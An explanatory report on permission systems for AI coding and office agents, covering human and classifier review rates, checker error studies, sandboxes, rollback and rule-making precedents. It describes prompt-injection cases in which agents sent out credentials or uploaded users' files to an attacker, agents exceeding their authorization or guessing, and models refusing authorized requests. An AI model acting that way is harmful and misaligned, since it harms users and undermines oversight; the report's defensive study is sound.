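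An agent can also hand part of a task to another agent, which receives the instruction as if it came from the user. The second agent's actions can then look fully authorized even if the user never asked for them. Claude Code checks the instruction when the first agent delegates the work, and reviews the second agent's full history before returning the results. This later review can only add a warning, because the actions have already happened.

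It is hard to decide where a chain begins and ends. If it covers only the last few calls, an agent that works slowly will stay under the limit. If it covers a whole month, Maria's agent may need approval to delete one file because it deleted 100 others three weeks earlier. Counting by task and by target seems a reasonable compromise, though separate tasks can still add up to something the company would have refused.

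### A few absolute prohibitions

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the danger but interpreted the user's words as giving more permission than they did. An absolute prohibition, which Anthropic calls a "hard deny", avoids that mistake because the user's permission doesn't matter. One hard deny is supposed to stop auto mode from sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can add their own hard denies.

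Such a rule also makes searching less useful, since the agent can't improve its chances by finding a more convincing sign of consent. The agent can still succeed when the reviewer fails to recognize the effect. Every absolute rule will also sometimes block something legitimate, such as publishing a report that the company wants the public to read. These rules are best suited to very harmful effects that users rarely want, such as sending passwords to a stranger.

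A longer list of prohibitions cannot replace a default rule. When Haiku 4.5 filled in the police form, it had a list of things it must never do, and none of them mentioned forms. Anthropic could now add "never submit a form", but that would also stop an agent from searching a library catalog. Requiring approval for any submission to a website that the user had not named would have stopped the false tip without anyone anticipating police tip lines.

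## Who judges an unforeseen action better, a person or a model?

Requiring approval helps only if the reviewer refuses the right actions. The reviewer can be the user or a second model, and researchers have tested both. The results depend heavily on whether an action is plainly dangerous or merely unauthorized.

### People approve almost everything

In August 2026, Anthropic compared human reviewers with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

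Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Adding a person as a second check would hardly have helped. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so a system that required both to approve would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, and allowed the other 110.

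Anthropic makes the product and published these results while making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic does not say how often they refused harmless commands. As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, the classifier still let 11% through. The study also used clearly dangerous commands. A call to hand_over is harder to judge, because whether it is harmful depends on what Maria wanted.

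In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were harmful. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may pay more attention to a plan than to a command that follows dozens of others, though they may also reject plans for being poor rather than unsafe.

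Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Outside Anthropic, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyzes 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they knew to look for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats.

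Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of commands that went outside the agent's task, such as reading a file of stored credentials. The command they missed most often, at 64.7%, was `npm run analyze`. It runs whatever script the project has saved under that name, and in the game the script sent data to an outside server. The game showed the script just above the prompt, but most players seem to have judged the command by its name. Players also refused harmless commands that looked alarming. For example, 45% blocked a routine command that deletes old build files.

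Even an attentive user may lack the information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### A person can grant permission

A person can authorize an action by approving it, so approving an action that nobody had authorized may not be a mistake. If the agent asks Maria whether it may transfer ownership to Tom and she agrees, she has authorized the transfer. A reviewing model can only infer what she has already permitted.

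In Yan's user study, a model caught more of the actions that went beyond the assigned task than people did. One group of participants decided on all 18 actions themselves, from plain descriptions, and blocked 59.6% of those that overstepped. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. These participants saw fewer prompts than the first group but were no stricter, approving 46% of the overstepping actions.

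Participants' answers varied with the action. In the group with the model, 84% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while 30% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Yan counts both actions as overreach because neither was part of the task, but some participants probably saw the phone call as a welcome extra. The 46% therefore combines carelessness with real consent, and the two can't be separated because participants were responding to a scripted day with no consequences.

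### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic had published error rates for an earlier version of its classifier in March. It tested that version on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | missed 5.7% |

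The 17% is the most relevant figure for unforeseen actions, but it is based on only about nine misses. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

The classifier's quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the same 52 actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The slower second stage cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, because it overturned some correct refusals along with the wrong ones.

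In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misread what the user had consented to. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code, or treat one earlier approval as covering later actions of the same kind. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

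Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages from the classifier. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A reviewer therefore needs to see the user's messages, even though it most often errs in interpreting them.

Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully checks every action. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The tester study does not contradict this advice, because it measured how people review in the middle of a long session, and a specialist checking one important change may do much better.

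### Requests with more than one reading

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests they had written to be ambiguous. The requests were to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similar jobs the agent should leave alone. For each request, they defined which targets the agent could change.

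The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81%.

Part of the gap between this figure and Anthropic's 17% comes from 51 missed edits to files inside the project, which auto mode's classifier does not review. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the project's list of stored files instead. Excluding the 51 edits, the classifier missed 64 of 91 actions, or 70.3%. It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it reviewed.

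The rest of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. The permitted and forbidden targets had similar names, so a command with the wrong target looked routine. The requests also didn't specify how much the agent was allowed to do. Ji and colleagues say their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's, because their tasks were chosen to test the limits of what the user had authorized, while Anthropic sampled ordinary work.

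On these tasks, auto mode only slightly increased the share the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues call their labels objective because a fixed procedure derives them from the request. But they dropped the word "my" from some requests, which then asked the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets, and they kept the set of permitted jobs the same. A reviewer might guess that other people's jobs were off limits, but the user had not said so.

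### Most of the broken rules had never been stated

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, published in November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, on the same 128 ambiguous tasks and 244 cases in which an attacker had planted instructions. They recorded each action that an agent submitted for approval and the checker's decision. All 143 actions that went beyond the user's authorization came from the ambiguous tasks.

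The checkers approved most of the unauthorized actions. Claude Code's approved 13 of 24 (54%) and blocked 37% of the authorized actions in the same tasks. Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and blocked 31% of the authorized ones, and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%) and blocked 10%. Qwen Code and Codex blocked a larger share of authorized actions than of unauthorized ones. The difference between the two shares was not statistically significant for any of the three products, so a block was almost no evidence of whether the user had authorized the action.

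The researchers then resubmitted the recorded actions, changing one thing at a time. Switching to a stronger model from the same company did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It did for Claude Code, but for a reason unrelated to judgment.

More information about the targets did not help either. Knowing that a job belongs to a colleague, for example, doesn't settle whether the user wanted it canceled. In a common test with nine models, the checkers missed 58% of the unauthorized actions without the extra information, 62% with the results of earlier tool calls, and 59% with those results plus facts such as each target's owner.

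In 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. Most people would also have trouble recognizing a violation without seeing the rule. Suppose Maria asks her agent to delete the old budget drafts, and some of them belong to Tom. If she meant only her own, the agent oversteps by deleting Tom's, but no reviewer could tell that from her request.

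Yang and colleagues next added the missing rule to each request. For example, one rule said that the agent could delete only files that were in the development area, belonged to the user and were part of a particular component. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
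|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs. Its drop in false blocks could be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that.

A stricter reviewer usually misses fewer harmful actions but wrongly blocks more harmless ones. Here both kinds of error fell, so the checkers were better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. In the earlier cost model, with H = 100 and 1% of actions harmful, review at Claude Code's original error rates would come to 1.14 per action, more than allowing everything (1.00) or refusing everything (0.99). With the rule stated, it would come to 0.15.

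The original-request figures in the table differ from those in the first run because the researchers repeated the decisions. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 unauthorized actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. This inconsistency helps an agent that keeps trying after a refusal.

Once the checkers had the rule, more information did help. In the common test, the rule alone cut misses from 58% to 9%. Adding tool results reduced them to 2%, and adding facts about the targets reduced them to 1%. A command to cancel a job often contains only the job's number, so a checker given the rule "only my jobs" still has to find out whose job it is.

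Stating the rules also improved the agents' own behavior. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the rules included, none proposed an unauthorized action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often failed for other reasons.

### When a failed review counts as a block

A stronger model appeared to do better only in Claude Code, where its refusals to answer counted as blocks. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual checker, Claude Sonnet 5, with Claude Opus 5.5, the misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. Opus 5.5 had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage of review, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker returns no decision.

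Authorized actions got the same treatment. In the test cases with planted instructions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorized actions. Opus 5.5 had not judged these actions at all, but the miss rate alone would have made it look like an excellent judge.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, found the same problem in other automated reviewers. They tested whether a reviewer blocks an operation when the user hasn't authorized it and allows the same operation when the user has. Many of the blocks came from failed reviews. Correcting the format of the reviewers' answers produced usable decisions but also changed which authorized requests got through. A second reviewer removed some errors but also rejected valid permission.

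Blocking after a failed review is still a sensible default, but a company should log these blocks separately from actual refusals, because otherwise a checker that has stopped working can look unusually safe.

### Can anyone state the missing rules in advance?

The experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the problem is missing authorization rather than weak judgment. Adding one rule made a much larger difference than using stronger models or providing more facts. But the added rules came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete and correct. The miss rates of 8% to 26% are therefore for checkers with perfect instructions. Yang and colleagues did not test the partial or mistaken rules that a company would usually have.

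*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) provides better support. Beno, whose employer, Agent Approve, sells a permission system, tested models on 2,643 artificial tool calls. Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, Jev 1.14, one of the leading models, detected 89.3% of rule violations but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. After Beno added examples of what each rule does and does not cover, it detected 98.2% and interrupted 4.8%. Detection improved in all 23 models he compared this way.

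Two language models had written the examples with access to the rulebook that determined the answers, but not to the test cases or the answers themselves. Beno later tested the same rules on 16 new scenarios, and detection improved in 22 of the 23 models. When he replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with descriptions of what they do, the ten strongest models detected almost as many violations as before. A rule can therefore cover a tool its author has never heard of. If Maria's company forbids "giving someone else control of a file" and explains where the boundary lies, a good model should identify hand_over as a violation.

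The rules that Yang and colleagues added were also general. Eight were enough for all 128 tasks, and they described permitted targets by owner, environment and component instead of listing each one. Maria could likewise say "only my own files" without anticipating every tool. That rule would protect Tom's drafts, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent may give Tom one of her own folders.

People may not write a firm rule even when one would work. In Yan's study, every action that read private information went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants who wrote rules chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Participants did not know what the agent would try to do, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

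When nobody has considered an effect, there may be no rule to find, as with Hart's toy cars in the park. A reviewing model can at most recognize that nobody has authorized the action. Someone with authority over the folder then has to decide whether to allow it, which is a better use of their time than looking for one dangerous command among 50 harmless ones. The prompt should describe what will change and who will be affected, because Maria can't judge much from the command alone.

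The permission system has to make sure somebody asks the person. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on requests that left out details and found they usually guessed instead of failing. They crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

A model can still misjudge actions when the rules on authorization are clear. In one of the runs with the rules stated, Codex's checker gave 76 of the 84 unauthorized actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. It approved those 16 despite the low authorization rating, usually on the grounds that they were small or reversible. A company that wants a stated limit to hold regardless of risk has to tell the checker so.

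Models can also refuse what the user has clearly authorized. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents on 135 pairs of tasks, with the same request authorized in one task and unauthorized in the other. Without information about who had written a document or what the user was allowed to do, the models handled both tasks correctly in 5.8% of pairs. With that information, they did so in 49%, but they still failed to carry out 37% of the authorized requests. When they gave a reason, they most often said the material was sensitive, such as personnel data.

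In other cases the user has authorized the exact command but does not know what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed it, and the tool also overwrote part of the project's source code. In another case, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. Because the permission was already explicit, a clearer request or a closer reading of it would not have helped. A reviewer that received a report of each command's actual effects blocked both.

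## Can an unforeseen action be tried without lasting harm?

Someone has to run a command, preferably where it can't do lasting damage, to report what it actually does. Besides allowing or refusing an action, a permission system can run it in a sandbox, simulate it, save the current state before running it, delay it so that someone can cancel, or let it run and record what happens.

### Sandboxes

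Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox added to Claude Code that October. Like the one in Codex, it lets commands change files only in the working folder. Commands can connect to the internet only through a proxy, a program that relays traffic to approved addresses. The operating system enforces both limits on each command and any program it starts. Without the network limit, a command could read secret keys and send them out. Without the file limit, it could alter the system to get around the network limit.

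The main advantage of a sandbox is that the permission system has to determine only the worst an action could do, not what the action is. If Maria's agent writes a new script to recalculate the budget, for example, a sandbox can let the script change only a copy of the budget folder and block it from contacting anyone, so the worst result is a ruined copy.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, a figure that measures interruptions rather than safety. The article also describes a test without such limits. In February 2026, a researcher at the company tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup but included a step to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer comparing the action with the user's request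 would have had little reason to object, because the instruction came from the user. A block on unapproved addresses would still have stopped the leak.

### Every opening needs a rule

Few useful tasks can be done in a completely closed sandbox. An agent may need to download software, write to a second folder or communicate with another program. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes separate settings for each, and somebody has to decide what each setting allows. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for this reason.

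A sandbox still needs categories to decide what a command may do outside it, and those categories can miss dangerous actions. For example, letting a command talk to Docker's control program effectively gives the command access to the whole computer, though the exception may look minor. If a command can write to a folder of commonly used programs, it can replace one of them, and the replacement may later run outside the sandbox.

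Approving an address can also permit more than the approver intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The upload was a misfiled action, since it matched the category "contact Anthropic" but delivered the files to the attacker. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any key but the user's, and describes an approved address as a "capability grant", because approving it permits everything a program can do there.

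Even reading a web page can leak private data, because the requested address can contain it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, examined 29 recorded attacks on agents in which they could identify the harmful action. A gate that only distinguished reading from writing would have stopped 18 of those actions for approval. A second gate that also treated web visits as possible leaks once the agent had read any data would have stopped all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second gate would have added nine approval requests to the first gate's 1,895.

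A sandbox can also be missing when it is needed. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to its documentation, though a company can change this. The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start.

### Simulation

A simulation, such as a dry run, shows what an action would do before it happens. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses dry runs in a group of agents that repair cloud services. If a tool has no dry run, the system can run the action on a copy of the files and show the differences. Maria would then see that a script deletes three rows and changes the total, which is easier to judge than the script itself.

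However, a dry run is only as reliable as the toolmaker's code, and a copy can differ from the original in ways that change the result. If the copy has no network connection, a script may skip the step that would have sent an e-mail. Somebody may also change the real files between the simulation and the action.

### Returning to a saved state

*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea of planning for reversal to the "saga" pattern, which database researchers proposed in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with another that compensates for it, such as a refund for a payment. Agent software has been slow to adopt the idea. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to reverse outside effects were rarer still.

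Boyang Yan, in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), tested a simple design that blocks known dangerous commands, runs known safe ones, and copies the project folder before running commands that change files. If such a command fails, the system restores the copy. This worked in all 20 tests of failed commands. But a script that deletes the wrong rows and then finishes normally counts as a success, so the system keeps the damage and discards the copy. The copying also increased the time for one installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, which is 39%, not the 14.5% stated in the paper.

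*STRATUS* instead checks the result of an action by scoring the condition of the cloud service, counting alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. It keeps a series of up to 20 commands only if the score is no worse afterwards. In one example, a faulty software update raises the score from 15 to 30, so *STRATUS* undoes it. Agents may take only actions that have a known way to be undone, and a deletion is replaced by a move to a backup. Chen and colleagues report that *STRATUS* succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of repair problems, which they attribute to its ability to undo and retry.

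The score reflects only the kinds of harm that somebody chose to measure, though. Giving away Maria's folder would trigger no alert.

A sandbox can save its state quickly enough to do so before every action. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes one that saves both the files and the memory of running programs. Restoring only the files could leave a program working from its memory of a file that no longer exists. DeltaBox saves only what has changed, which in tests on software repair averaged 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files per step. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds and restoring took 1.86 milliseconds, compared with about a second and about half a second for two other sandboxes. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox to let agents explore many solutions, but a permission system could use it to save before every action instead of deciding which actions need a backup.

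The saved state must also include whatever the action changes. *Returning to Development States* (2026) tested a task whose progress was stored in a database outside the project's version control. Agents that resumed from a full snapshot solved it in four of five attempts, while agents that got back only the source files never solved it.

### Reversibility as a test

A permission system could also use reversibility to decide which actions need approval. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes:

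| Class | Can someone undo the effect? | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | there is nothing to undo | act |
| Restorable | yes, exactly | act, then notify the user |
| Compensable | a further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | ask, or use an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | only with another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask each time |
| Irreversible | no | never act without approval |

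An effect is restorable only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Any call the system does not recognize counts as irreversible, which is the strictest class.

Assigning tools to classes still requires judgment. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 tools in the irreversible class, more than half of those that change anything. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the original ones, and 67 were stricter.

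Irreversible calls seem to be much rarer than tools that can make them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible. Requiring approval only for those calls would interrupt the user about once every 125 calls. But Claude classified the calls, nearly half of them came from software engineering, and unforeseen actions may be less reversible than ordinary ones.

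*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that refuses any change it could not undo well enough. The gate looks for steps that would reverse a call and scores each from 0 to 1. Effects on the outside world score 0. If the lowest score is below 0.80, the gate refuses the call. For example, if the designers rate a cancellation fee as a loss of 0.3, a booking with that fee scores at most 0.7, so the gate refuses it.

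Kang and colleagues tried this with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, and stronger models often did worse. One stronger model's average score in the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm. Still, customers often want things that nobody can fully undo, so a gate also needs to consider what the user has authorized.

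### Delay

With a delay, the system holds an action for a set time and then runs it unless somebody cancels. For example, Maria's agent could leave an e-mail in the outbox for ten minutes and notify her. This works even for messages and payments, because nothing is sent until the delay ends.

A delayed action goes ahead unless Maria cancels it, whereas a prompt waits for her approval. If she reads 30% of the notices in time and recognizes 90% of the harmful actions they describe, she stops 27% of all harmful actions. During an overnight run, she would probably stop none. A delay also slows the agent if its next step depends on the result.

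Some actions can be undone for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command shell driven by a language model, proposes that outside services return the conditions for undoing each call, including any deadline. If one service calls others, the earliest deadline applies to the whole request. For example, if a travel service books a flight that Maria can cancel for 24 hours and a hotel room that she can cancel for one hour, she has one hour to undo the whole trip. Other services might cancel the action but keep the payment, or offer no way to undo it.

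### Recording without blocking

SELinux and AppArmor, two Linux security systems, restrict what each program can do, but both have a mode that mainly logs actions instead of blocking them. In SELinux's permissive mode, according to Red Hat's *SELinux states and modes*, the system logs the actions its rules would have blocked but lets them all run. The AppArmor manual describes a similar "complain" mode, which allows and logs whatever the rules do not cover. Explicit prohibitions still apply in that mode, according to AppArmor's *aa-complain* (2026).

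Administrators use these modes to find out which rules a program needs. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* recommends running in permissive mode, resolving the problems in the log, and then turning enforcement on. A program that would have stopped at the first refusal keeps running, so the log also shows what it tries next. But in this mode SELinux records only the first of a series of identical denials. A company that uses a similar mode for agents should record every denial, since giving away one folder is very different from giving away 200.

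Recording actions without blocking them gives no protection, and an action can do all its damage the first time it appears in the log. Red Hat therefore advises against permissive mode on production systems. Recording also works better for a web server, which does much the same thing every day, than for an agent, which gets new tasks. It is safer to record actions inside a sandbox or a test account, where mistakes do little harm.

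### Three actions in Maria's office

The new budget script's effects are local and reversible. The system saves the folder, runs the script without network access, and restores the folder if the totals are wrong. The main danger is that Tom edits the same file before Maria notices the mistake. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring the whole file always erased later edits. A method that compared the saved version, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the file as it was for a person to resolve. A permission system should therefore check for later changes before it restores anything.

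Closing a browser tab can have a local but irreversible effect. Suppose Maria has typed comments on the budget into a web page, and the agent closes the tab to tidy up. This discloses nothing to anyone else, but her text may be gone, and a backup of her files would not help because the text was never in a file. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in an editor with formatting, but recovered text if the page had saved every change locally. So "close tab" has no single correct class. The system should save the text first or, if it can't, ask Maria.

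The call to hand_over takes effect outside the local machine, so a sandbox without network access would only block it. Restoring a saved copy of the folder would not return ownership to Maria, who may need Tom to give it back. If the agent had given the folder to a stranger instead, getting it back would not remove any copies of its contents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that designers should judge an undo by its consequences, because reverting a local file does not retract a release.

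The company can still learn what the tool does by transferring a folder of invented data between two test accounts. Anthropic recommends trying outside tools on fake data first, but warns that a supplier can change a remote tool after the test. The test also can't show whether Maria wants Tom to own the real folder, so that transfer should wait until she approves it, or at least be delayed long enough for her to cancel it.

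If the wrong person receives the folder anyway, someone has to decide how to limit the damage. The agent could quietly ask for the folder back, or the company could also warn everyone whose salary was in it. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to compare plans for repairing harm caused by an agent. When two people rated the same pair of plans, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. So an agent can't assume that Maria or her company would want the remedy it would choose.

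## How should a missing category be added, and what applies until then?

A default rule settles only the current call. If Maria's company refuses hand_over today, it will have to refuse it again tomorrow, and the default will apply until someone writes a rule for transfers of ownership. That might take an afternoon or several years. Medicine, drug law, AI regulation and agent software all have procedures for adding a category, and they work at very different speeds.

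### Codes held in reserve

WHO keeps some ICD-10 codes blank for emergencies. *Chapter XXII Codes for special purposes*, a listing from Britain's National Health Service, includes WHO's explanation that electronic systems can't always accept a new code in an emergency. Every system already recognizes the blank codes, so doctors can use one as soon as WHO defines it. Of the 20 codes from U06.0 to U07.9, nine are defined in the listing and 11 are still blank.

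WHO used one of the blank codes, U07.0, for vaping-related disorders. It became valid for immediate use on September 24, 2019, according to HIAcode's *U07.0 Vaping-Related Disorder* (2020). The next code, U07.1, went to COVID-19. CDC's *New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus* (2020) reports that WHO declared an emergency on January 30, 2020, its classification committee met the next day, and WHO then set up the code. The disease still had a temporary name, which changed on February 11, but the code stayed the same.

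WHO added codes for COVID-19 in stages rather than trying to anticipate everything at once. Its *Emergency use ICD codes for COVID-19 disease outbreak* (2024) lists the additions. In February 2020 there were codes for confirmed cases and for suspected or probable ones. In September, after requests from member states, WHO added codes for a past infection, for conditions that follow COVID-19 and for an inflammatory syndrome associated with it. In January 2021 it added codes for vaccination and for adverse reactions to a vaccine.

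A reserved number doesn't help until a country adopts it. The United States has its own version of the list, and CDC first planned to introduce the COVID-19 code on October 1, 2020, eight months after WHO's committee met. In March, CDC moved the date to April 1 and called the off-cycle update "unprecedented". The vaping code also took effect in the United States on April 1, a little over six months after WHO issued it. The American Hospital Association's *CDC to implement ICD-10-CM code for vaping-related disorder* (2020) reports that by the end of January, the vaping outbreak had put more than 2,700 people in the hospital, 60 of whom died.

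The routine American procedure explains some of the delay. According to RACmonitor's *News Alert*, an applicant submits a suggestion with clinical evidence, and CDC presents selected proposals at public meetings in March and September, where nobody makes a decision.

Maria's company could build blank categories into its permission system too, so that an administrator could switch one on for every agent within minutes. A doctor can recognize a COVID-19 patient from a definition, but software needs a test for which calls belong in the new category. The administrator would have to supply that test as a list of tools, a pattern in the arguments, or a description for a reviewing model to apply.

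### Temporary bans

Some drug laws let officials control a substance first and investigate it afterwards. EUDA's *Perspectives on drugs* describes the temporary class drug order, which the UK introduced in November 2011. An order quickly brings a named substance under the drug laws for up to one year, giving the government time to find out whether it needs permanent control. Before Britain's blanket ban of 2016, a new substance was generally legal to sell until an order or the permanent list named it.

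Other countries chose different conditions and time limits. In Latvia, a public health agency can ban distribution of a substance for up to a year once the EU's early warning system or one of five national authorities has reported it. In Slovakia, the health minister can list a substance for up to three years if there is reasonable suspicion that people are abusing it and suffering harm. Hungary requires a quick assessment before listing a substance and a full one within a year.

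These laws require only weak evidence because the ban is temporary. A company could do the same with a tool it does not understand. It could forbid process_item for two weeks because of one odd log entry, and use that time to find out what the tool does.

### The AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems largely by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. A model that can screen applicants, write software and answer medical questions has no single intended use, and the proposal had no category for it. Chatbots built on such models became popular while the EU was still negotiating, so the law it adopted in 2024 includes a category for general-purpose models. The duties for companies that make these models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

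Adding a category to a finished law is harder, so the Act includes a shortcut for its list of high-risk uses. Under the 2024 text, the Commission can add a use without a new law if the use falls within one of the eight areas already on the list, such as employment or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block the addition within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Adding a use outside those areas would require ordinary legislation. Until a new use is added, the duties for high-risk systems don't apply to it, though the Act's bans and other laws still do.

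A use can also be listed well before anyone has to comply. The 2024 text gave companies two years to prepare for the listed uses, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving them longer.

The two conditions let the Commission make small additions quickly while leaving larger ones to the legislature. A company could divide the work similarly. The administrator of Maria's office could put a new tool into an existing category, while whoever is responsible for security across the company would decide on a new category such as "transfer of control."

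### What happened to the proposed tool labels

The Model Context Protocol's four risk labels have not changed since March 2025. In March 2026, its maintainers reported five open proposals for new labels or closely related features. One, on trust and sensitivity, came from GitHub and OpenAI, which had found gaps while using the protocol in their own products. Another was for a comprehensive set of labels. The other three were for one label each: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint.

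None of the five proposals has become part of the protocol. An interest group formed in April to consider them together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists the two broader proposals on the group's agenda as drafts, but omits the three single labels. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the protocol. The July release contained many other changes, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new risk labels. In late November, Model Context Protocol's index of proposals listed none of the five as accepted or final.

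Anyone who wants a new risk label will probably have to wait some time. The November roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) does not list new risk labels as a priority, and it says that proposals outside its priorities face "a longer queue and a higher bar". Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal also needs a working prototype and a sponsor. The sponsor is normally a working group, so the interest group would first have to find or start one. A proposal without a sponsor after 180 days becomes "dormant", which means the maintainers close it without rejecting it. Its supporters can revive it by finding a sponsor.

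The next release is due on March 30, 2027. According to a November post from Model Context Protocol (2026), every proposal must be complete two and a half months before its release, which here means mid-January. A proposal that misses the date moves to a later release. September 2027, 18 months after the maintainers reported the five proposals, is therefore a more realistic target for a draft with no sponsor. Until then, clients have no standard label for distinguishing transfers of ownership from other changes.

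The maintainers have some reason to be slow, because toolmakers and clients come to depend on whatever they add. Under a policy adopted this year, they must announce a feature's removal at least twelve months in advance. Their users also want different things. Model Context Protocol explains that developers of autonomous agents mostly rely on sandboxes and see confirmation prompts as friction, while large companies want more labels.

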